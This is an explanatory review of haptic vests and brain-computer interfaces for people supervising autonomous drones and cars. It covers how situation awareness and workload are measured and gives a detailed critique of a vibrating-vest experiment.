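# Tactile and brain-computer interfaces for controlling autonomous systems: the evidence on operator performance and safety

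## Supervising autonomous machines by touch and by brain signals

Tactile interfaces and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) connect a person to a machine without relying on a screen. A tactile, or haptic, interface passes information through the skin and muscles, for instance as a vibration or a push felt through a joystick. A BCI records brain activity and turns it into commands or an estimate of the user's state. Engineers have tried both on drones, cars, aircraft and robots that do part of their work without human help. The operator is the person who steers, supervises or can intervene in such a machine.

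Most operators supervise autonomous machines from screens, and people who watch automation tend to miss its failures. Interest in touch and brain signals comes largely from this known weakness. The choice of channel matters for performance and safety, and also for meaningful human control, which requires that a machine's actions respond to human reasons and that a person can bear responsibility for them.

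### Manual control, shared autonomy and supervisory control

Suppose one operator has four drones searching a flooded valley for stranded people. Under manual control, the operator flies one drone with a pair of sticks and decides every turn and climb, while the other three have to hover.

Under shared autonomy the operator supplies goals or partial commands and the machine works out the rest. The operator pushes the stick roughly towards a rooftop; the software estimates that the rooftop is the target, corrects for the wind and steers around a power line. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe several ways of dividing the work. Control can pass from one side to the other at set points, or each side can handle a different part of the task, with the operator positioning the drone while the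 software aims the camera. The software can also blend the two commands continuously, most simply as a weighted sum:

u_final = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_AI

Here u_human is the operator's command, u_AI is the software's, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the software's share. If the operator commands 4 metres per second towards the power line, the software commands a stop, and α is 0.75, then the drone moves at 1 metre per second. Some systems vary α during the task, raising it as an obstacle gets closer or as the estimate of the operator's goal becomes more certain. If that estimate is wrong, the blending pulls the drone away from where the operator wants it.

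Under supervisory control, the operator marks out four search areas, the drones plan and fly their own routes, and the operator watches the map and video and steps in when needed. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of its chief scientist, Mica Endsley, puts this arrangement one step below full autonomy on a scale that starts at fully manual. The difference is that a supervisor can still set goals and intervene. Its example of full autonomy is a system on F-16 fighters that takes control at the last instant before the aircraft would hit the ground, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot. A machine can also have different levels of autonomy for different functions: a drone may navigate alone but leave the operator to judge whether a shape on a roof is a person.

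One operator can supervise more drones than they can fly, but the difficulty is then in allocating attention rather than steering. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) write in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that a supervisor who fails to turn to the high-priority task in time can make the whole system less effective, sometimes with catastrophic results.

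### The out-of-the-loop problem

A supervisor needs situation awareness at the moment of stepping in. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working alongside AI, uses Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. For example, a drone operator sees that one drone's battery is at 30 per cent and that the wind has risen (level 1), understands that the flight home will now take more charge than the flight out did (level 2), and foresees that the drone will come down in the water unless it turns back within two minutes (level 3). An operator can reach level 1 without the other two, and accurate readings on a screen guarantee only level 1.

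A later meta-analysis by Endsley found 47 studies, several of them on military operations and aviation, in which situation awareness predicted performance. This count does not show how strong the link is or how often researchers looked for one and found none.

The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when operators become less aware of a situation because a machine is doing the work. People who only monitor are slow to notice that something has gone wrong, and then slow to work out what it is and what to do. The U.S. Air Force attributes this to three causes. Interfaces often give little feedback on what the automation is doing. People monitor poorly, and their vigilance sometimes falls after as little as 30 minutes. They also take in information passively when they watch, rather than using it to act. "Human operators are poor monitors," Professor Amy Pritchett said in Aerospace America's *Professor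 Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*. Pritchett added that most autonomous systems cannot detect when they are reaching their limits and call for help, so the supervisor has to wait for something to happen and then try to intervene in time.

Better automation does not solve this problem. Human-factors researchers describe a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results while everything works but can worsen them when it fails. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its overseer is to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Intermediate levels of automation, where the operator keeps some of the work, raise situation awareness compared with full automation, but the National Academies judge the gain generally too small to solve the problem. They also point out that making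 a system's workings more visible helps only once the operator is looking at it. People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their vision, such as one drone out of four beginning to fail.

Who decides when to switch control between operator and robot also matters. In *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2025), participants guided a robot through a simulated office while working on a second task. At any time they were either driving the robot remotely (teleoperation) or watching it drive itself (remote monitoring). In one condition the participant chose when to switch modes, and in the other the robot did. The researchers recorded completion time, collisions, time spent in teleoperation and performance on the second task. They also asked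 participants about trust, ease of use, situation awareness and workload, using the NASA-TLX questionnaire for workload. Participants worked more efficiently and reported less workload when the robot did the switching, but they had better situation awareness when they did it themselves.

One plausible explanation is that a person who must decide when to take over has to keep track of the robot. Another is that participants who made the decisions may only have felt better informed. They rated their own awareness, as in the SART questionnaire, rather than answering factual questions about a paused simulation, as in the SAGAT test.

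Evidence is mixed on whether the operator or the system should set the level of automation. The National Academies call the first arrangement adaptable automation and the second adaptive automation. They cite a 2021 review by Calhoun that found adaptable automation generally better for workload, task performance and preference, though on a limited research base. Arie and colleagues found the opposite for workload and efficiency. Their participants had a second task, so the result is consistent with a drawback the National Academies mention, that busy operators may have no time to change the level themselves. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, tested a third arrangement in which either the operator or the software could switch the level. In simulation, this improved workload and performance on a secondary task. With a real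 robot, the operator and software conflicted over control.

### Touch

Haptic interfaces come in two main types. The first uses vibrotactile cues, which are vibrations on the skin whose place or pattern carries information. Small motors in a vest, belt or seat produce them. The drone operator's vest might buzz on the left side when the westernmost drone loses its position signal, with faster pulses for more urgent trouble. The second type uses force. Motors inside a joystick or steering wheel push against the hand, so that the stick stiffens as a drone nears the power line. In haptic shared control, the operator and the automation both apply force to the same control. The software senses the operator's force, and the operator feels the software's push directly and can yield to it or push back harder. With the weighted sum described above, the operator learns how much the software contributed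 only by watching what the drone does.

Force feedback reaches operators only while they are holding the control, so it mostly suits manual control and shared autonomy. Vibration suits supervision because it can reach operators who are looking elsewhere with both hands off the sticks, as supervisors normally are.

The usual theoretical argument for touch is multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed from the late 1970s onwards. According to the theory, people draw on several partly separate stores of mental capacity rather than one general store. *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (Wickens, 2008) describes four dimensions that separate these stores: the stage of processing (perceiving and thinking versus acting), the code (spatial versus verbal), the sense (sight versus hearing) and, within sight, the type of vision (focal for detail versus ambient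 for orientation and movement). Two tasks interfere less with each other when they fall on different sides of these divisions, but they still interfere somewhat because watching and listening both use general perceptual resources.

A simple version of the model scores the interference between two tasks from 0 to 8. Each task adds 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult, and the pair gets another point for each of the four dimensions on which they overlap. For example, an operator might be scanning video for survivors, a difficult task, when an easy text alert arrives. The demands of the two tasks add 3 points. Both tasks involve perception, sight and focal vision, but one is spatial and the other verbal, so overlap adds 3 more, for a total of 6. If a voice reads the alert out instead, the tasks overlap only in their stage, perception, and the total falls to 4.

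Wickens reports a test of the model on driving-simulator data covering nine combinations of road difficulty and ways of presenting a second task. The model accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in drivers' responses to unexpected hazards and 92 per cent of the variance in the second task, but it predicted lane keeping poorly. That version left out ambient vision, which lets a driver glance down and stay in lane, and the drivers also gave lane keeping priority.

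Wickens's multiple resource theory has two gaps as support for tactile interfaces. Its sensory dimension contains only sight and hearing, and Wickens lists touch among the open problems, so applying it to a vibrating vest is an extension by analogy. The theory is also most useful when several tasks together overload a person, whereas a drone supervisor in a quiet hour has capacity to spare and is more at risk of a lapse of attention. A vibration may well help there too, but the reason would be that it is hard to ignore. That could also make it a nuisance, since it can draw attention away from something more important.

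### Brain signals

Every BCI contains a decoder, an algorithm that converts recorded brain activity into something a machine can use. Researchers commonly sort BCIs by what the user has to do.

In an active BCI, the user produces a signal on purpose, commonly through motor imagery. Imagining a movement of the left hand typically weakens certain rhythms, at roughly 8–13 and 14–30 cycles per second, over the right side of the brain, and a decoder can treat that change as "turn left". A reactive BCI reads the brain's response to an outside stimulus. In flicker systems, several lights on a screen flicker at different rates, and attending to one strengthens activity at the matching frequency at the back of the head. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Edelman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that flicker systems reach some of the highest rates of information transfer and can distinguish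 more than 100 targets. They also occupy the user's eyes, which is a drawback for someone already watching four video feeds.

A passive BCI estimates the user's state, such as fatigue, workload or the recognition of a mistake, while the user works, and it takes no commands. It could alert a supervisor whose attention lapses or trigger a change in the level of automation. The National Academies list physiological measures among the possible triggers for adaptive automation. With such a trigger, the system would control when the level changes, the arrangement that reduced situation awareness in the study by Arie and colleagues.

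BCIs also differ in whether their electrodes sit on the scalp, as in electroencephalography (EEG), or inside the head. The comparison below follows Edelman and colleagues.

| Method | Surgery | Signal | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | None | Covers the whole brain, but weak and noisy after passing through the skull | Almost anyone; some studies have thousands of participants |
| Stentrode, an electrode on a stent | Insertion through a blood vessel | Limited to tissue near the vessel; mainly commands for the feet | Patients in research studies |
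| Electrode grid on the brain's surface | Opening of the skull | Wide coverage, less detail than electrodes in the tissue | Patients in research studies |
| Electrode array in brain tissue | Brain surgery | Detailed activity from hundreds of sites, with quality that may not last | Patients in clinical trials |

Brain implants have produced more impressive control than EEG, including control of robotic arms and the decoding of speech, but only in small numbers of patients, often with wires running from the implant to the decoding hardware. Because implants require brain surgery, which few employers could ask of a healthy drone operator, the evidence relevant to ordinary supervisory work is mostly on EEG. EEG is harder to use outside the laboratory because walking and head movements distort the recording.

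The case for BCIs is that they allow control without hands. The first to benefit are people paralyzed by a spinal cord injury, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. For some of them, a slow and unreliable command is far better than none. A BCI is much harder to justify for operators who can use their hands, because it has to work better than a joystick or add something useful while their hands are busy.

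Designers often make up for a weak signal with shared autonomy. If the decoder can identify only the target, such as a rooftop, the software can fly the drone there, which raises α in the weighted sum. The drone may land well even though the decoder is poor, so a good landing alone is weak evidence of how much control the operator had.

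## How situation awareness and workload are measured

A machine can perform well while its operator contributes little, so researchers testing a vest or a headset have to measure the operator as well as the machine. Most measure situation awareness and workload, but they have no agreed method for measuring situation awareness. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, write that test programmes commonly require a system to maintain or improve situation awareness, yet lack a standard metric for it. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies and found 38 tools. They sort these into operators' ratings of themselves, observers' ratings, questions with right and wrong answers, and physiological signals. Observers' ratings are used mainly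 in health care, while research on drones and automated cars relies mostly on the other three.

### Freezing the simulation: SAGAT

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. Before the experiment, the researchers work out what an operator has to know to reach each goal and write questions about it. During the task, the simulation stops without warning and the screens go blank. The participant then answers questions such as which drone has the lowest battery (level 1), whether that drone can still get home (level 2) and which drone will finish its search area first (level 3). The simulation resumes, and the researchers later score the answers against what was true when it stopped.

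Freezing the task at random times keeps participants from preparing, and asking a wide range of questions keeps them from memorizing only what they expect to be asked about. Moens and colleagues recommend waiting at least three minutes before the first freeze, spacing freezes three to six minutes apart, keeping each under two minutes and asking about 10 to 15 questions each time. They also advise against adding scores across levels of situation awareness.

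SAGAT takes a lot of work, because researchers have to write new questions for every task, and it hardly works outside a simulator. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes that the interruptions make it hard to use in real traffic. The researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that the questions themselves also act as cues. For example, an operator who has just answered a question about batteries may then watch the batteries more closely.

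### Asking during the task: SPAM

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), participants answer questions while the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. Francis Durso and colleagues developed it in the 1990s on the view that awareness sometimes means knowing where to find a fact. An air traffic controller, for example, does not need to remember an aircraft's call sign but must be able to find it immediately when the aircraft has to turn. Most participants answer correctly because the answer is usually on the screen, so the score is their response time.

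Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, measured situation awareness in 12 experienced air traffic controllers as they handled simulated traffic. An experimenter phoned each controller's desk and, once the controller picked up, asked a question such as which of two aircraft was lower or whether two flights would come into conflict. The controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up and about 4 more to answer. Separating the two times matters because a busy controller picks up late regardless of how much they know about the traffic.

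The comparison of SAGAT and SPAM comes mainly from Endsley (2021), *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. Endsley mainly compared their sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted. SAGAT did so in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that followed the intended procedure with an adequate sample. SPAM did so in 64 per cent of its studies. The two measures predicted performance about equally well.

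Endsley also used the review to answer SAGAT's critics. None of the 11 studies that tested whether SAGAT's freezes harmed performance or workload found any harm, while 6 of 15 studies found harm from SPAM. Endsley answered the complaint that SAGAT tests memory by reporting that its scores showed no relation to working memory. Endsley also argued that SPAM has its own distortions, because participants can look up the answer and can put off a question until a quiet moment.

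These replies are only partly convincing. Unchanged performance does not rule out changed awareness, and Moens and colleagues consider that question still open. Almost all the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by its inventor, although the underlying studies had many different authors. Published studies probably contain better questions than unpublished ones. Counting only studies with adequate samples was bound to raise the figure, because larger samples detect more differences. Moens and colleagues still recommend SAGAT as current best practice, which seems fair given the thin evidence for the alternatives.

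### Operators' ratings of themselves: SART

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that R. M. Taylor published in 1990. It has three parts, and operators fill it in after the task, usually on scales from 1 to 7. Demand asks how much attention the situation called for: how unstable, complex and changeable it was. Supply asks how much attention the operator had to give, including alertness, concentration and spare capacity. Understanding asks how much information the operator had, how good it was and how familiar the situation seemed. The short version has one rating for each part and the long version has ten ratings in all. The total is

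situation awareness = understanding + supply − demand

An operator who rates all three parts at 5 scores 5. If the wind drops and the drones need less attention, the demand rating might fall to 2 and the score rise to 8, although the operator understands the situation no better.

SART takes a minute, is free and works in a real control room. Its weakness is that it depends on operators knowing what they have missed. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 1998 comparison in which SAGAT captured the accuracy of operators' knowledge, while SART reflected their confidence and their opinion of their own performance. Moens and colleagues report that most later studies found no significant correlation between SART and tests with right answers. Outcomes can also affect the ratings, since an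 operator whose drones all returned may remember having been well informed.

Even experts can misjudge how much they know about a situation. Sulistyawati, Wickens and Chui (2011), in *Prediction in Situation Awareness*, gave SAGAT questions to 16 fighter pilots in simulated air combat and asked how sure they were of their answers. The pilots were least accurate, and most overconfident, on questions about what would happen next. A supervisor relies on such predictions to step in early.

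SART scores also overlap with workload. Wang and colleagues cite a factor analysis of ratings by licensed control-room operators. This method groups ratings that rise and fall together, and it grouped demand and supply with the workload questionnaire's items on mental demand, time pressure and effort. Understanding was the only part of SART that did not group with them. Two of the three terms in the formula may therefore largely reflect how hard the task felt. Wang and colleagues' own experiment, on a vibrating vest, measured awareness with SART alone, so this weakness applies to its results.

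Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2022) argue in *The Level of Measurement of Subjective Situation Awareness and Its Dimensions* that the three parts of the formula lie on separate scales, so combining them has no clear meaning. For example, if operators with a vest rate understanding 6, supply 4 and demand 3, their total is 7. If operators with a screen rate them 4, 7 and 3, their total is 8. But if a point of understanding counts double, the vest scores higher, by 13 to 12, and the questionnaire does not set how much a point of understanding is worth relative to the other parts. Reporting the three parts separately avoids the problem.

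A higher SART score gives little reason to believe that operators knew more, but SART can still be useful as a measure of their confidence, which matters because a person who feels well informed may not check again. SART and SAGAT also need not agree, because they are built on different theories. Salmon and colleagues point out in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* that SAGAT follows Endsley's three levels, while SART follows Taylor's view of awareness as a balance of attention and understanding.

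### Workload: NASA-TLX

Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) in 1988. After a task, the person rates six dimensions of workload, which are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, the person also goes through all 15 possible pairs of dimensions and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A dimension's weight is the number of times it is picked.

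For example, a drone supervisor might rate mental demand 80 (weight 5), time pressure 60 (4), effort 70 (3), frustration 40 (2), performance 30 (1) and physical demand 10 (0). Multiplying each rating by its weight and dividing the sum by 15 gives 64. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which here gives 48, so two studies can report different workloads from identical ratings.

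*Design Matters* (2025) warns that studies differ in how the scale looks and in whether researchers round the ratings, which may bias results. The HRI Scale Database, which checks questionnaires against guidelines for developing them, gives the NASA-TLX a rating of 38 per cent (*NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*, 2025). *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) extends its objection about the separate scales to the overall score. Comparing two interfaces within the same experiment is safer than comparing results between experiments, and comparing them on a single dimension is safer still.

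The six dimensions may also overlap. Among Durso's controllers, ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort correlated with one another at between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These four ratings were in effect a single rating of workload, distinct from the controllers' rating of how well they had done. Because they rated each half-hour scenario only once, at the end, their answers could not show when the work had been hard. This is a problem for measuring supervisors' workload, since an hour of their work may contain 58 dull minutes and two frantic ones.

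### Does awareness predict performance?

If situation awareness matters for safety, people who score higher on it should perform better. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021) gathered 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The mean correlation was 0.26, which means that awareness accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. The plausible range for any single correlation ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings better awareness might go with slightly worse performance. They concluded that interventions that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

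This estimate is lower than earlier reviews suggested, partly because of how those reviews selected evidence. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) criticized a 2019 synthesis by Endsley for scoring and selecting effects by statistical significance. In a study of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. If the true value is 0.26, every study of that size that passes the filter overstates it by at least two-thirds, and the studies that fail are left out. A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), pooled 87 studies and describes the link with task performance as moderate. Together, the reviews support a real but loose connection between situation awareness and performance.

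The link between awareness and performance may look loose partly because awareness is treated as one quantity. Durso and colleagues tested each controller with SAGAT, SPAM and SART, each in a different scenario, and counted the control actions remaining at the end, where fewer meant more efficient work. Controllers who correctly answered more SAGAT questions about the future had fewer actions remaining, while those who correctly answered more about the present had more. Four controllers who did well only on the present averaged 24 remaining actions, and two who did well only on the future averaged 8. Attention to the current picture may have left less for planning. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, because the groups were tiny and the researchers chose their predictors from many candidates under a lenient threshold.

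The same controllers also worked through two scenarios with planted mistakes, such as a pilot reading back an instruction wrongly. They caught 50 per cent of the scored mistakes when working alone and 54 per cent with a partner. No score from SART, SAGAT or SPAM predicted how many mistakes a controller caught alone. With a partner, correct SAGAT answers about the present accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in the number caught. The scores came from other scenarios, so a weak link was to be expected, but these results give little support for replacing planted mistakes with a quick questionnaire.

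### Eye tracking and other physiological signals

Questions interrupt the operator and ratings come too late, so researchers would like to infer awareness from bodily measurements while the operator works. Eye tracking is the most common method. Moens and colleagues report that how often and how long people look at something tends to correlate with their awareness scores, but a review they cite found no such link for blinks or pupil size. Even the better indicators are unreliable. Of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation. Gaze also changes with workload, emotion and lighting, and it mainly reflects perception, the first level of situation awareness.

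Smith, Tristan Endsley (not Mica Endsley) and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to cover all three levels of situation awareness. Thirty-one people did four tasks at once in a NASA flight simulation, including taking over when the autopilot failed. They wore six sensors, which recorded brain activity by EEG, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. The simulation froze 12 times, and each time they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level. The researchers then fitted models to predict the scores from the sensor data.

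Q² measures how well a model predicts data it has not seen. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse. A single model using all the sensors scored 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total. Models trained on randomly shuffled scores had a Q² of about −0.25, so the signals do contain some information. Combining a separate prediction from each sensor raised Q² for the total to 0.41, and using only EEG and eye tracking raised it to 0.48.

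That last figure is probably too good, because Smith and colleagues chose the two sensors after seeing which had done best on the same data. Every participant contributed trials to both the training and the test data, so the results do not show how well the models would work for a new operator. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring trials, so a test score could include some of the same answers as a training score, and the shuffled comparison would not reveal this. Smith and colleagues say that the models may not yet be useful for intervening in real time. A signal that seems to track awareness may instead track workload or fatigue, which researchers also try to estimate from brain activity.

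### From awareness to safety

The measures bear on safety in different ways.

| Measure | What a better score can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | Operators knew more of what the researchers asked about | Whether they would notice a hazard outside the questions, or act on it |
| SPAM | Operators could find or recall a fact quickly while working | Whether they would have looked without the question |
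| SART | Operators felt better informed or less stretched | Whether they knew more |
| NASA-TLX | The task felt less demanding | Whether it felt easier because they had stopped checking the machine |
| Eye tracking, EEG | Attention went to the right place, or signals resembled those of well-informed moments | Whether operators understood what they saw |

Planting hazards and counting how many the operator detects comes closer to measuring safety, provided that researchers also count false alarms, because an operator who reports a hazard every few seconds will miss very few. Detection counts still don't show whether the operator intervened in time. For example, a drone flying at 10 metres per second will hit a power line 30 metres away in three seconds. If the operator notices the line after two seconds and needs two more to find the right control, the drone will crash, but a study that scored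 only detection would record a success.

A test of safety has to record whether the operator responded, how quickly, whether the response was right, and what happened to the machine. Even then, a single measure of performance can mislead. In Durso's experiment, an expert also rated the controllers as they worked, and across four scenarios these ratings hardly agreed with the count of outstanding actions (correlations between −0.47 and 0.14).

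Experiments also make hazards far more common than at work. The controllers in Durso's study faced five planted mistakes in half an hour, while the supervisor of a reliable drone fleet may go weeks without one. People miss rare events more often, so detection rates from a short, eventful session probably overstate what operators would achieve with the same interface on an ordinary shift.

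## A vibrating vest for monitoring autonomous cars and drones

A vest with small vibrating motors can signal the direction of a hazard while the wearer looks elsewhere. Wang and colleagues at Cranfield University in the United Kingdom tested whether such a vest gives people monitoring an autonomous car or drone a better understanding of the hazards around it. Earlier experiments had nearly always combined vibration with a screen, so it was hard to tell whether vibration was enough by itself. The Cranfield experiment therefore included a condition with the screens off.

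Eighteen people took part, nine women and nine men aged 24 to 35, all postgraduate students or research staff. They monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone, each with screens only, the vest only and both. Each person did three trials in each of the six conditions, in a session of up to two hours.

In the car scenario, eight other vehicles surrounded the car, about 50 metres away. In the drone scenario, the drone had 14 others around it, with five above, five level with it and four below. Each trial began with about ten uneventful seconds. A one-second sound then marked the start of the hazard, and up to three of the other vehicles or drones closed in at 15 metres per second. Participants pressed a key when they felt sure of what had happened, and said aloud how many hazards there had been, where they had come from and in what order. They then filled in the SART and NASA-TLX questionnaires.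 They did not steer, brake or give commands during the trials.

### How the vest coded direction and height

The vest is a commercial model with 40 motors, 20 on the front and 20 on the back. *Haptic Directional Awareness in Virtual Reality* (2024) used the same model to guide people towards targets and warn them of hazards in a virtual scene.

For the car, only the vest's back panel vibrated. Each of the eight hazard positions had its own spot on the panel, which vibrated for one second to show the direction of the approaching vehicle. Even a vehicle coming from straight ahead produced a vibration on the wearer's back.

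For the drone, the back panel again gave the horizontal direction and the front panel gave the height. A drone from the upper layer added a vibration on the upper chest, and one from the lower layer added a vibration on the abdomen. A drone at the same height caused no vibration on the front. To recognise a drone coming from above and to the right, the wearer had to combine a vibration on the back with one on the chest.

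Wang and colleagues acknowledge that wearers had to translate between places on the vest and directions in space. They also cite research in which people recognised vibrations on the torso less accurately when the vibrations indicated both direction and height. They chose to vibrate single spots after pilot tests in which sweeping vibrations worked well for one hazard but confused people when there were several.

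Training took eight to ten minutes. The experimenter repeated the patterns until each participant could consistently identify them one at a time and reported feeling confident, but participants did not have to reach a set score. The trials then presented up to three patterns in a row.

### The SART and NASA-TLX results

The questionnaire ratings below are averages over the 18 participants, on ten-point scales. Higher demand and higher workload are worse.

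| Condition | Demand | Supply | Understanding | SART total | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, screens only | 3.90 | 4.50 | 4.99 | 21.28 | 4.74 |
| Car, vest only | 3.46 | 4.56 | 5.27 | 23.69 | 4.64 |
| Car, both | 3.70 | 4.72 | 5.88 | 25.45 | 4.81 |
| Drone, screens only | 5.76 | 5.09 | 4.30 | 15.98 | 5.44 |
| Drone, vest only | 4.67 | 5.17 | 4.95 | 21.52 | 5.53 |
| Drone, both | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.09 | 21.52 | 5.79 |

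The SART total comes from ten ratings, three for demand, four for supply and three for understanding. For the car with screens only, it works out as

3 × 4.99 + 4 × 4.50 − 3 × 3.90 = 14.97 + 18.00 − 11.70 = 21.27

which matches the table apart from rounding. The formula that Wang and colleagues print adds up only three supply ratings, but this would give 16.77, so they evidently used all four. On these scales a total can lie anywhere between −23 and 67.

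For the car with both screens and vest, the paper's table gives a total of 25.45, but its text gives 23.69, which is also the total for the vest alone. The same calculation with the three components gives 25.42, so the table is right and the figure in the text is probably a copying error.

The choice of interface accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in SART totals that remained after setting aside differences between participants and between car and drone (partial eta squared 0.355, p < 0.001). Compared with screens only, the vest alone raised the total by 0.77 standard deviations, and the vest and screens together raised it by 0.80 (Hedges' g, which adjusts for small samples). By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect. The vest alone and the combination did not differ significantly from each other.

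The vest alone added 5.54 points for the drone and 2.41 for the car. The difference between these gains was not significant (p = 0.227), and the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large difference, so it is unclear whether vibration helps more when hazards can come from above and below.

The drone was harder to monitor than the car. With screens only, the total awareness score was 5.30 points lower for the drone. Higher demand lowered it by 5.58 points and lower understanding by 2.07, but participants also reported paying more attention to the drone, which added 2.36 points under the scoring formula. The comparison is confounded because the drone scenario had more hazard positions and a more complicated vest code, and Wang and colleagues did not systematically balance the order in which participants monitored the two.

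Workload was higher for the drone and hardly differed between interfaces (partial eta squared 0.041, p = 0.46). Wang and colleagues conclude that the vest improved awareness without adding workload. In *Full-Body Haptic Cueing for Augmented Operator Perception*, people who steered a simulated drone swarm with vibrating vests and sleeves also became more aware of the drones' positions without reporting more mental workload.

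At Cranfield, however, the workload test had low statistical power. Wang and colleagues put it at 0.39, meaning that an experiment of this size would detect a true difference as large as the observed one only about four times in ten. Even that looks too high, because they give their test on demand a power of 0.94 although it missed significance (p = 0.072). When researchers calculate power from the observed result, a near miss normally corresponds to a power of about 0.5. The analysis also did not include an equivalence test, which would be needed to show that workload stayed the same. In such a test, researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then try to rule it out.

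### Where the drone gain came from

The largest gain from the vest alone, 5.54 points for the drone, splits into three parts:

- Understanding rose by 0.65, which adds 3 × 0.65 = 1.95 points.
- Supply rose by 0.08, which adds 4 × 0.08 = 0.32 points.
- Demand fell by 1.09, which adds 3 × 1.09 = 3.27 points.

Lower demand therefore accounted for 59 per cent of the gain and better understanding for 35 per cent. The drones behaved the same way with the vest as with the screens, so the situation had not become less demanding. But it may well have seemed simple to someone facing blank screens and feeling at most three short bursts of vibration, because they received so little information about it. The formula counts lower perceived demand as higher awareness.

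The workload ratings fit this reading. Participants who rated demand higher also tended to rate workload higher in all six conditions (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.90). Yet demand fell by 1.09 while workload rose by 0.09. Both should have fallen if the vest had made the drone easier to monitor. Wang and colleagues suggest that switching off the screens freed the attention participants had been using to scan them. If so, decoding the vibrations may have used up that attention.

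The drone total was also 21.52 with both screens and vest, but its components differed. Of the gain over screens only, 2.37 points came from understanding, 1.64 from supply and 1.50 from demand. Wang and colleagues were right to report the components, because the two conditions would look interchangeable from the totals alone.

The interface had a significant effect only on the understanding component. Averaged over car and drone, participants rated their understanding higher with both the screens and the vest than with the screens alone (g = 0.86), which is the experiment's firmest result. Their ratings were also slightly higher with both than with the vest alone (g = 0.37). The vest alone did not significantly improve on the screens alone (g = 0.48, p = 0.092).

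### Whether vibration is enough on its own

Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that "the haptic channel alone is sufficient for hazard awareness in supervisory monitoring". Several features of the experiment make this conclusion hard to accept.

The vest received the hazards' exact positions from the simulator that launched them, while participants with only screens had to find the hazards themselves in four camera views. The experiment therefore changed both the sense used, touch or sight, and whether participants had a perfect hazard detector. Testing on-screen arrows drawn from the same data would have separated the two effects.

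The drone's camera views may also have had gaps. The car's cameras each covered 120 degrees. For the drone, the researchers replaced the left and right views with views up and down. If the drone's cameras were also 120 degrees wide, the front and back views together covered 240 of the 360 degrees around it, and another drone approaching from the side at the same height could have appeared on no screen. The vest would have signalled it, so some of the vest's advantage could come from information that the screens never showed.

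A working vest would depend on sensors and software that miss some hazards and report others that do not exist. Suppose that the software misses one hazard in 50 and raises one false alarm an hour, and that a real hazard arises once in 100 hours. An operator with only the vest would miss the same one hazard in 50 and feel about 100 false warnings for each true one, with no way to tell them apart. Screens would let the operator check the vest, but the simulated vest never made an error, so the experiment could not show how much this check helps.

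At Cranfield, each hazard appeared after about ten seconds, and a sound announced it in every condition, including the one with screens only. Participants therefore didn't have to notice that something had changed, which is one of the hardest parts of a supervisor's job. The experiment measured how they interpreted a hazard once they knew it was there.

Participants also did not have to act on the vibrations, and they had no time limit. A drone that starts 50 metres away and flies at 15 metres per second arrives in 3.3 seconds. Three one-second vibrations played back to back take 3 seconds, so an operator who waited for the last one before deciding would have about 0.3 seconds left to move the drone. The researchers logged when each participant pressed the key, but the paper does not report these times.

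The most serious gap is that the paper does not report how often participants answered questions about the hazards correctly. After every trial, they said how many hazards there had been, where they had come from and in what order, and the simulator had a record of the right answers. All the evidence of better awareness comes from SART, which reflects people's confidence more than their knowledge.

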